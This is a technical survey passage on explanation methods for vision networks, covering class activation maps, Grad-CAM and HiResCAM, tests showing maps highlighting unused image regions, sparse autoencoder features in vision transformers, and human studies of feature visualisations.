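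### A weighted sum of activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAMs for networks that end in a particular way. Global average pooling reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to its mean over all positions, and one linear layer turns these means into class scores. For a chosen class, let wₖ be the weight of channel k and Aₖ(i, j) its activation at row i and column j. The map is

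M(i, j) = Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j), summed over all channels k.

The class score is the mean of M over all positions, plus any bias, so the map divides the score exactly among the grid positions. Zhou and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet to give them this ending, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Suppose a photograph shows a terrier on a lawn, and the layer has only three channels and three positions.

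| Channel | Weight for "terrier" | Head | Body | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog faces | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grass | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Class activation map | | 7 | 4 | −5 |

A class map cannot show what any one unit responds to. We cannot recover the three channels from the bottom row, because a single channel with an activation of 3.5 at the head and a weight of 2 would produce the same 7. The grass channel has the highest activation, but its weight is negative and heatmaps usually show only positive values, so it doesn't appear. If we chose a class with a positive weight for grass, such as "golf course", the map would highlight the lawn even though no unit's activation had changed.

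The map is exact only for the grid. Laying it over the photograph requires the spatial alignment assumption, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a "huge leap of trust", although the way convolutions preserve layout gives it some support.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with other endings by computing the weights from gradients. If y is the class score before the softmax and Z the number of positions in the grid, the weight of channel k is its average gradient:

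αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions.

The Grad-CAM map is ReLU(Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)), where the sum runs over the channels k. The ReLU sets positions that count against the class to zero. Without it, the error in locating objects rose from 60 to 75 per cent.

HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

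H(i, j) = Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j), summed over all channels k.

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, such as a ResNet, channel k has the same gradient wₖ/Z at every position, so the three maps agree apart from scale and the ReLU. They can differ in networks such as VGG, whose fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position.

To see the difference, suppose a channel with two by two positions has an activation of 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer takes input only from the top half, where the gradient is 1.

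| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the bottom right corner a value of 0.5 × 4 = 2. After the usual rescaling, this would be the brightest point on the map, although the activation there has no effect on the output. HiResCAM correctly gives it 0. Averaging can also hide a channel that affects the output. If the gradient were 1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, the channel's weight would be 0 and it would contribute nothing to the Grad-CAM map.

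Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a bias plus the sum of weight times activation over all channels and positions. Each gradient equals its weight, so HiResCAM shows the terms of that sum. This guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer, and with further ReLUs above that layer it has the same weakness as gradient times input, which gave the two-patch conjunction unit a total of 1.9 when its activation was 0.9.

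### Two routes to a single unit

One valid way to get from a class map to a single unit is to take one term of the sum. The term wₖ × Aₖ(i, j) is the channel's own activation map multiplied by a single number, so it adds no information about location, but it does show how much the channel matters for the class. In the terrier example, the dog-face channel adds 6 to the total over all positions, the fur channel adds 5 and the grass channel subtracts 5.

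Zhou and colleagues used this idea to find "class-specific units" in a modified AlexNet, ranking its channels by their weight for each class. Channels for dog faces and body fur ranked high for "Lakeland terrier", and channels for sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked high for "living room". They identified what each channel responds to from its top-activating images, cropped to its estimated receptive field, not from the class maps. Ranking by weight ignores whether a channel is active in a particular image, so for a single image it makes more sense to rank channels by weight times total activation.

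The other method replaces the class score y with a hidden unit's activation and weights the channels of an earlier layer. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that y can be any differentiable activation. The resulting map shows which positions in the earlier layer support the unit's activation.

Grad-CAM's averaging is poorly suited to locating the image region behind a single neuron. A neuron in AlexNet's conv5 layer takes input from a 3×3 block of conv4's 13×13 grid, so at least 160 of the 169 positions have zero gradient, like the unused corner in the two-by-two example. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all 169 positions and uses the result as that channel's weight at every position, so it can highlight a position on the far side of the grid that has no connection to the neuron.

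HiResCAM gives zero outside the block of positions that feed the neuron. Inside the block it is exact, because an active neuron's output is a bias plus a weighted sum of its input activations, just like a class score after one fully connected layer. If the target is instead the channel's summed activation, most positions in the earlier layer can have a gradient, so averaging the gradients distorts the map less.

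The exactness ends once there are more ReLUs between the two layers. Results for class scores also suggest that Grad-CAM works worse further down. Selvaraju and colleagues found that it located objects less well in earlier layers, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found that it performed poorly except near the final layer in all seven networks tested.

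### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied whether Grad-CAM highlights unused positions in larger networks. They began with a proof about an untrained network that consists of one convolutional layer, ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The pooled grid has an even number of rows, and the linear layer's weights for the bottom half are all zero. The remaining weights and the filter values are independent random draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the network has V filters, with V greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position is at least

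((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖.

Here h × w is the size of the convolutional grid and h′ × w′ is the size of the pooled grid. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the norm of the image patch at that position (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The bound is therefore positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including the half that the network cannot use.

Grad-CAM's positive average at unused positions in random networks is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. In a random network, the weighted sum of activations at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average over many random networks must be positive, even though an unused position has about an even chance of being blank in any one of them. The stronger evidence is that a patch's location doesn't affect its Grad-CAM value.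 If the same patch appears in both halves, it gets the same value in both, though only one of the two can affect the output.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying untrained networks by citing theoretical work in which weights stay close to their starting values during training. This happens only under certain conditions, so their experiment with a trained network is stronger evidence.

For that experiment, they removed the last pooling layer from a VGG-16 network, so that a 14×14 grid with 256 channels fed the first fully connected layer. They fixed the weights for the grid's bottom nine rows at zero and trained the network on ImageNet. Pixels low in the image could still affect the top five rows, whose receptive fields reach far down. Tracing these fields back to the image showed that only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image, could not affect the output.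 The network's top prediction was correct for 66.5 per cent of the validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the zeroed weights.

They then made two image sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows of one photograph sit above the bottom 54 rows of another of the same class. STACK-GEN contains pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3 of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, which they cropped so that the lower animal is mostly in the unused zone. For each map, they divided the norm of the values in the unused zone by the norm of the whole map. The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100.

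| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM multiplies a channel's whole grid by one weight, and these methods differ only in how they compute that weight. AblationCAM, for example, removes the channel and measures how far the class score falls. This avoids gradients but still gives the whole grid a single weight, so it does not solve the problem.

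These figures are ratios of norms, so a score of 22.7 means that the unused zone accounts for about 5 per cent of the map's sum of squared values, not 22.7 per cent of the highlighted area. If each zone were evenly bright, the unused one would be about 41 per cent as bright as the rest. The unused zone takes up 24 per cent of the image, so a uniform map would score √(54/224) × 100, or 49.1. EigenCAM is slightly worse than that. Scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

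HiResCAM gets a perfect score and its map is accurate for the grid, but the enlarged map misses pixels that can affect the output. HiResCAM's values are zero in the bottom nine grid rows, so the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 136 pixel rows, or 61 per cent of the image. Yet 82 of those pixel rows can affect the output through the receptive fields of the top five grid rows. How much this matters depends on how strongly those pixels affect the output, which one could check by covering them.

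A different construction gave the same result as this experiment, which might seem artificial because few people would use a network with most of a layer's inputs disconnected. Rao and colleagues made 2×2 collages of photographs that VGG-19 or ResNet-152 had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. They passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and gave it its own classifier, so the other three could not affect its score. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class. Grad-CAM maps for the top left photograph highlighted both, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions and applies the same channel weights in all four quarters. Layer-CAM, which does not average the gradients, avoided this error.

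Both tests use altered networks so that the irrelevant pixels are known for certain. The averaging step is the same in unaltered networks, and it causes errors wherever later layers treat positions differently. The size of these errors is harder to measure in ordinary use, because no zone is known to be unused.

### Finding the object and finding the evidence

There is a good case for using CAM methods to explain class scores. They take little compute, and Grad-CAM passed the 2018 randomisation tests that guided backpropagation failed, so its maps depend on what the network has learned. CAM methods can also expose mistakes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more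 female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

CAM methods are also good at locating labelled objects. In ImageNet's localisation challenge, a system has to name an object and draw a box around it. Zhou and colleagues drew the box around the largest region above 20 per cent of the map's maximum. Their best system learned only from class labels. With five guesses per image, it failed on 37.1 per cent of test images, compared with 34.2 per cent for an AlexNet trained on labelled boxes. On photographs of 200 bird species, their boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box in 41.0 per cent of images, compared with 5.5 per cent by chance.

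For VGG-16 with one guess, Selvaraju and colleagues report a localisation error of 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 57.2 per cent for CAM, counting images that the network misclassified. Among correctly classified images, the box was right about 62 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 64 per cent with CAM, so Grad-CAM's small overall advantage comes from using the unmodified network, which classifies better. In a version of the pointing game, Grad-CAM scored 70.6 per cent and a rival method scored 60.3 per cent. The game checks whether a map's brightest point falls on the labelled object, and this version also gives credit for a blank map when the class is absent.

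Locating the object is evidence of a correct explanation only if the network uses the object. In an example from Draelos and Carin, a network recognises trains by their tracks, so a correct map would highlight the tracks and have a low IoU with the train. An incorrect map could score higher, and this seems to have happened in their experiments on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They used two networks for which HiResCAM is exact at the last grid, but Grad-CAM had the higher IoU on both (31.8 against 29.1 per cent, and 29.4 against 28.9 per cent). For most classes, crowd workers also judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients spreads the highlight beyond the positions the network used, so it covers more of the object.

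An experiment with adversarial changes shows the same gap. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned the airliner class a probability above 99.99 per cent. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still located the animals, which the researchers describe as robustness. But each map is rescaled to its own maximum, so the maps don't show that the network assigned almost no probability to either animal.

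Comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion maps is a more direct test of whether it finds the evidence the network uses. Over 2,510 images, the two had a rank correlation of 0.254, which is weak but higher than the correlations for CAM (0.208) and guided backpropagation (0.168). Some of Grad-CAM's advantage over pixel-level saliency maps comes from using the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to that layer, both located objects about as well as Grad-CAM.

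### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In recent deletion and insertion tests, Grad-CAM beat a random ordering of pixels, but by very different margins. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the area under the deletion curve was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random order, where lower is better. The insertion areas were 0.888 and 0.605. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases from leaf photographs, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925, but random order already reached 0.902. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found Grad-CAM to be one of the two strongest class-specific methods on breast scans, but the ranking of methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, a problem that also affects discrepancy maps.

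How faithful an explanation is also depends on the network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) compared 90 versions of three networks and found explanations of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt more faithful than those of VGG-16. It attributes this to the more complex architectures. For Grad-CAM, another possible reason is that ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, so averaging the gradients loses no information, whereas VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers.

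Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether maps change with the class. They compared the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in the maps for a network's top two predicted classes, and tested whether the median overlap was below 50 per cent. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed this test with DenseNet-201 but not with ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. It also failed with DenseNet-201 when the maps came from a normalisation layer just after the last convolution.

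A large overlap between the maps for a network's first and second choices can be correct. The two classes are often closely related, such as two breeds of terrier, and the same head and fur may support both. In a ResNet, a map taken from the grid just before pooling divides the class score exactly among the grid positions, so overlap there would reflect the network itself rather than an error in the map. However, a map with a large overlap cannot explain why the network preferred one breed to the other.

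Two methods are designed to isolate that difference. Williamson and colleagues remove the part of the class gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with that class. Kim and colleagues score each position for the class and subtract its average score over all classes. In Williamson and colleagues' tests, the resulting maps overlapped less, but deleting their brightest pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much as deleting Grad-CAM's. Pixels that distinguish two classes do not always contribute the most to the score.

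A method can locate objects well and still fail a randomisation test. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), Layer-CAM had the best pointing-game score of the existing methods, but its maps persisted when the classifier's weights were randomised. Such maps may highlight the most prominent object, whatever the class.

The way people display the maps can also mislead. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examined networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. One Grad-CAM map was almost entirely dark. Others showed nearly the same blob for every type of defect, and seemed to vary mainly because the wafer was visible through the transparent overlay. Viewing the heatmaps without the photographs underneath would have revealed that the blob barely changed.

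*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests Grad-CAM and a saliency map on a network trained to rely on a small marker in a 5×5-pixel corner of the image, so the location of the evidence is known. The network's accuracy was 98 per cent on images with the marker and 63 per cent on images without it. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the marker in 100 per cent of marked images, but it also fell in the same corner in 92 per cent of unmarked images. The saliency map's brightest point fell there in 56 per cent of unmarked images.

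The book considers this a strength of Grad-CAM, since the map exposes the network's shortcut even when the marker is absent. This helps someone auditing the network, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what caused the response to one photograph. The empty corner may affect the score if the network treats a missing marker as evidence against a class. Alternatively, the highlight may come from weights that Grad-CAM applies to the whole grid. Covering the corner of an unmarked image and measuring the score would help distinguish these two explanations.

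## Transformers and sparse autoencoder features: firing in one place, driven from another

In a vision transformer, self-attention lets every patch influence every token, so in a late layer the token for a patch of floor may hold information about a face on the other side of the picture. Researchers now often study these networks through sparse autoencoder features, and they usually show a feature by marking the patches whose tokens activate it most. If the information in those tokens came from elsewhere in the image, the marks don't show its source.

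### How a feature comes to fire on the background

An SAE processes each token separately. For a token with vector h, the activation of feature k is

zₖ = max(0, wₖ · (h − d) + bₖ),

where wₖ holds the feature's weights, bₖ is its bias and d is an offset that all features share. The SAE then rebuilds h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training reduces the error of this reconstruction and penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on each token. Nothing in the formula depends on which patch the contents of h originally came from.

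Suppose an image has two patches, lawn on the left and a dog on the right. Each token is a pair of numbers for lawn content and dog content, so the tokens start as (3, 0) and (0, 4). An attention layer copies only dog content. Each token attends equally to both tokens, so each receives half of the dog's 4. The residual connection adds this to each token's original values, giving (3, 2) for the lawn and (0, 6) for the dog. An SAE feature then computes max(0, 2 × lawn + dog − 7).

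| Left patch | Right patch | Activation at left token | Activation at right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | Lawn | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | Dog | 0 | 0 |

The feature behaves like the scene network's neuron that fires on grass only when animals are nearby. Its activation map would mark only the lawn, although blanking either the lawn or the dog stops the feature from firing.

### Maps made of active patches

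Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 features, on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They used every token from CLIP's second-to-last layer, including the class token. To show where a feature is active, they multiply each patch of the photograph by the feature's activation there, so inactive patches go dark. They call the result a "spatial attribution" and describe the bright patches as contributing to the concept. But the method uses only the activation at each token, so the result is an activation map. Both descriptions fit one of their examples, in which a feature for hens fired on the hen in two pictures of different styles.

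In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) also illustrate features with the image patches where they are most active, then test them by editing the network's activations. They change a feature's activation, rebuild the token, add back the original reconstruction error and compare the network's outputs before and after. Changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species. Suppressing a feature for sand or grass affected only that part of a labelled scene.

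These edits, like the steering that Ferrando and colleagues used to name features, show what a feature does to later layers but cannot show which part of a photograph makes it fire. In the two-patch example, a researcher could set the feature to zero at the lawn token and measure the effect on the output without learning that the dog made the feature fire there.

### Tracing a feature back to the input patches

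Han and colleagues applied saliency methods to this problem in 2025 with an approach called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). It takes a feature's activation at one token as the output and gives every patch p of the input image a score A(p) for its influence on that activation. The scores form the feature's instance-specific effective receptive field on that image. The 2026 extension by Kim and colleagues keeps the method but renames it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE).

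The experiments used CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with 24 layers. For each layer, the researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to rebuild tokens at several levels of detail at once, on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They then passed gradients or relevance back from the feature through the SAE's encoder and the transformer. They compared plain gradients, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and AttnLRP as ways of scoring the patches. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores by running the network on many copies of the image with different patches hidden and fitting a linear model to the results.

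AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. Each part of a token's update is an attention weight multiplied by a content vector from some token. AttnLRP splits the relevance of this product equally between the weight and the content. The content's half goes back to the token that supplied the content, and the weight's half goes back to the two tokens whose comparison produced the weight.

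Even AttnLRP may not rank the distant object first. In the two-patch example, the lawn contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the feature's sum and the copied dog content contributes 2, so AttnLRP would rank the lawn well above the dog, although the feature needs both. An attribution map that highlights a distant object is informative, but the feature may still depend on a distant object when the map highlights only the firing patch.

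AttnLRP scores each channel of a patch's token, and Kim and colleagues combine these scores into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This number is never negative, so a patch that suppresses the feature can look like one that supports it. In an appendix, they show in a related setting that how channels are combined can reverse a ranking. Channel scores of (1, −1) add up to 0 and scores of (0.4, 0.4) add up to 0.8, but the square-root rule gives 1.41 for the first pair and 0.57 for the second.

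### "Despair", "Three" and the class token

The main example is a feature from layer 22 that Han and colleagues call "Despair". In one image, its most active token lies on the floor in the background, while the attribution map highlights spilled pills. They say the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. The map alone cannot establish this, because it scores patches one at a time, and the pills could score high even if the feature didn't need the face. Covering only the face, or only the pills, would test the claim.

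Another feature in layer 22 was most active at apparently arbitrary places. The attribution maps for three of its top images highlighted three round objects, a group of two dogs and a person, and the digit 3 on a ball. Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature represents the number three. The images fit that reading, which seems hard to reach from the active patches alone. But three images are few, and a feature for small groups would also fit the first two. For "Knight Armor", a feature in layer 20, the top images already showed knights, and the attribution map narrowed the evidence to the metal surfaces.

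Some features fire only on the class token, which has no location in the image, so there is no active patch to show. Attribution can still trace them to the pixels. For a layer 5 feature that Han and colleagues call "Green image", the attribution map highlights green areas across the whole scene. Han and colleagues also found class token features for white and brown fur, a beige glow and low resolution. No heatmap can trace low resolution to a single region, because it is a property of the whole picture.

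### What the insertion tests measured

Han and colleagues compared attribution with activation ranking in insertion tests that started from a blank image, and plotted the results for layers 9, 16 and 22. Revealing patches in order of attribution recovered the activation faster than revealing the most active patches first, and AttnLRP did best of the four methods. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for features that fire on their own evidence. The 2026 paper says more cautiously that attribution "generally outperforms" activation ranking in this comparison, with integrated gradients close behind AttnLRP.

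The mostly blank images are as unnatural here as in other insertion tests, and early in the test, attention spreads over more than two hundred blank tokens. We also learn little about class token features from the comparison, because they give us no patches to rank by activation.

The researchers omitted the deletion test because it could not separate the methods. Whichever ranking they used, removing the top patches from the full image immediately took the feature's activation to zero. This result deserves more attention because it also holds for activation ranking, where the top patches are the ones on which the feature fires. If removing those patches stops the feature from firing, they are hard to dismiss as merely correlated with it. For example, blanking either the lawn patch or the dog patch takes the lawn-and-dog feature's activation to zero.

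Two less interesting explanations are possible. Removing a patch may stop the feature from firing at that position almost by definition. Covering the object while leaving the firing patch visible, and reading the activation at the same token, would avoid this problem. The feature may also be so fragile that blanking any patch stops it from firing. Removing randomly chosen patches would test for this.

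### How many features fire in the wrong place

Han and colleagues inspected by hand the first 100 features in each of seven layers between 5 and 22. They counted a feature as non-local if its most active patches did not match its attribution map. The few non-local features before layer 9 were all class token features. The share of non-local features rose in later layers and peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22.

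The researchers acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. It also relies on the attribution map being correct, so an error in AttnLRP would count as an error in the activation map. With a count of 14 out of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 per cent, even if the features were a random sample. The poster for the paper calls them random, while the paper refers only to the first 100. In some Matryoshka designs, the first features are the most general, so the first 100 could differ from the rest.

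The trend with depth is more believable than the exact percentage because it fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that influence becomes much more global midway through a vision transformer. The count also gives some support to ordinary activation maps, since even in layer 22, roughly six features in seven had most active patches that were consistent with the attribution map.

### Causes and attributional evidence

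The 2025 paper says its maps show which patches "causally drive" a feature. The 2026 paper mostly refers to "attributional evidence", calls the insertion test a proxy, disclaims "formal causal identification" and leaves intervention tests to future work. The weaker wording is right for the maps themselves, because AttnLRP divides an activation by fixed rules and, as the two-patch example showed, the shares need not match the effect of removing a patch.

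The insertion test intervenes on the image, so the 2025 paper has some causal evidence that the selected patches together can activate the feature on a blank background. Showing that the pills caused the activation in the original photograph requires changing that photograph. One would replace the pills with plausible floor, leave the firing patch alone and check that the activation at that token falls. Replacing other regions of the same size should have less effect, and the result should hold with several kinds of fill. Adding pills to a photograph without them would show whether they can activate the feature in a normal scene. To test how information from the pills reaches the firing token, one could block attention from that token to the pill tokens, although the information may also travel through a third token.

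Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, come closer to this standard. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three features that contributed most to the class score was active almost everywhere except on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" features. To find what the features depend on, they used RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the feature's activation over all the masks that leave a given pixel visible:

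Γ(p) = E[z(x with mask m) | m leaves p visible].

With 8,000 masked copies per map, the animal consistently came out as the most important region, even though the feature fired around it. Because this evidence comes from changing the image, it does not depend on how a method divides relevance inside the network. The masked images are still unnatural, but the result is based on thousands of different combinations of patches rather than on one order of revealing them.

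The RISE maps do not show that the background is unimportant. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 when a dog patch and at least one of two lawn patches are visible, and 0 otherwise, and each mask hides each patch with a probability of one half. The average activation is 0.75 when the dog is visible and 0.5 when a particular lawn patch is visible. The dog scores higher because the feature always needs the dog patch but needs only one of the two lawn patches. Fel and colleagues describe the features as representing "not the object, but the object exists", and such a feature needs some background to fire on.

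They also suggest why a network would learn this. DINOv2's classifier uses the class token and the average of all patch tokens, so evidence for a rabbit counts even if it is in the tokens for grass patches. Spreading the evidence could help when something hides part of the animal. This explanation is plausible, but the masking experiment does not test it.

Other features in the same SAE respond to a token's position. Three of them fire in every image, on tokens at the left, at the right or at the bottom. In a single photograph, the map of a feature that fires on the left could seem to pick out whatever is there. Averaging a feature's map over many images reveals this dependence on position, because the average for a feature that responds to content should not be much stronger on one side.

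### High-norm tokens and registers

A token's position can also mislead because some networks reuse background tokens as storage. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reported that in several large transformers, a small share of tokens had vectors with far larger norms than the rest, and that these tokens tended to lie on uniform areas such as plain background. These high-norm tokens seemed to have lost information about their own patch and to hold information about the whole image. The paper proposed training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. This removed the high-norm patch tokens.

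In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated these tests on more networks. They classed the 2 per cent of each network's tokens with the largest norms as high-norm, then trained linear models to reconstruct a patch's pixels from its token and to classify the whole image from a single token.

| Network | Pixel error, normal token | Pixel error, high-norm token | Accuracy, normal token | Accuracy, high-norm token | Accuracy, class token |
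|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 337 | 926 | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 573 | 984 | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3-M | 801 | 1,506 | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 383 | 522 | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |

In the first three networks, high-norm tokens are worse than normal tokens for reconstructing their own patch but better for classifying the image. DINOv2-S has no clear outliers, and its highest-norm tokens classify images about as well as the others. A randomly chosen normal token is enough to pick the right class out of 1,000 for at least half of the images. Some of these normal tokens lie on the object, but information about the object still seems to spread well beyond the outliers.

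Some of the original claims were too broad. High-norm tokens also occur in small networks, and bright spots in the class token's attention map do not always coincide with them. In DINOv2-G, a linear model predicted the exact grid position of 45 per cent of normal tokens and 8 per cent of high-norm ones, but in OpenCLIP-B accuracy was slightly higher for high-norm tokens. Transformers that restrict attention to windows or shrink the grid between layers showed other patterns.

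An SAE feature that describes the whole scene can fire on a single patch of blank sky. Long token vectors can make this worse. Before the bias and the ReLU, a feature's sum grows in proportion to the token's length, so a very long token can top the ranking even if its direction matches the feature only moderately. Stevens and colleagues scale all tokens to the same length before training, which removes this effect but leaves the scene-wide information in the token. Han and colleagues used an OpenCLIP model of a size that Darcet and colleagues had found to produce high-norm tokens, so these tokens may also account for some of the non-local features they counted. Comparing the lengths of the tokens on which those features fire with the lengths of the other tokens would show how many.

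*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that the position of a high-norm token can mean very little. The researchers moved the high norms to other patches, or to an extra token outside the image, by activating a small set of "register neurons" at chosen positions. This requires no training, so it suits getting cleaner maps from an existing network. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) instead adds registers by retraining a small part of the network, which may alter the features under study.

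Registers do not make the remaining patch tokens local. The DINOv2 model that Fel and colleagues studied had four registers and still had "Elsewhere" features. Hundreds of its SAE features fired only on the registers, and the ones the researchers inspected responded to properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. Only one feature fired exclusively on the class token, and it did so in every image. In CLIP, Han and colleagues found class token features with visible content. Registers may have taken over this role from the class token in DINOv2, although the two networks also differ in their training.

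### When the active patches are good enough

Several studies find that features fire where people would expect. In *Mammo-SAE* (2025), which applies an SAE to a network for reading mammograms, seven of the ten features most associated with suspicious calcifications were strongly active inside the areas outlined as calcifications. The match was weak for masses. Fel and colleagues found that the 50 features most useful for dividing an image into objects all fired along the objects' edges. Such agreement makes an activation map more credible, but other parts of the image may still contribute to the activation, as the lawn-and-dog feature shows.

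Another option is to start with more local tokens. *CFM* (2026) uses the content vectors that CLIP's patches supply to the class token's attention, before that attention step mixes them. Features learned from these vectors were better localised than those learned from a single vector for the whole image. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens.

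Scoring a feature by where it fires can hide what drives it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) discards the class and register tokens, then scores features by how well their active patches match outlined objects, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of an image's 256 patches and an "Elsewhere" feature fires on the other 216. The feature's F1 score for "rabbit" is zero, even if it fires only when a rabbit is present. If most of those 216 patches are grass, it scores well for "grass".

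## Tests with people and with units of known meaning

If a set of pictures shows what drives a unit, people who have studied them should be able to predict how the unit responds when part of a new image is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Other researchers have trained units to represent named concepts, such as "brown wing", and checked whether maps for those units highlight the right part of the image.

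### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Zimmermann and colleagues studied 18 channels of InceptionV1, one drawn at random from each of two branches in nine layers, and averaged each channel's activation over its grid. They took top-activating images from ImageNet and moved a 90×90-pixel square, about 16 per cent of the image, over each one. The square was filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. For each image, they kept the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both and chose the one they thought activated the channel more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

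Each participant also saw one of four sets of nine reference images, or no references. The first set contained feature visualisations, the second contained other top-activating photographs, and the third mixed the two. The fourth contained the same photographs as the second, blurred except for one 90×90 patch. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the patch that kept the unit's activation highest when the rest was blurred, so these references showed people where the important content was.

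In each condition, fifty crowd workers completed 18 main trials each. They were right 60 per cent of the time without references and 67 per cent with feature visualisations (the paper's abstract gives 68). The other three sets, including the blurred one, gave 66 to 67 per cent. The gain is about one more correct answer in 18 trials. Two of the researchers also answered every trial and did only 1 to 6 points better, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

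Simple rules that don't depend on the unit did almost as well. Choosing the version whose square hid less of the main object was right 63 per cent of the time, as was choosing the version whose square hid the less varied area. For the first rule, three of the researchers judged which object was the main one, with coin tosses replacing their answers where they were unsure. Using a majority vote of the three instead would have raised the rule's accuracy to 70 per cent, higher than the crowd workers achieved with any references.

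### What the blurred references can show

The blurred references, this experiment's closest test of a heatmap, did not measurably improve accuracy over plain photographs. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The cue was also coarse, since a 90-pixel square can contain a dog's whole head.

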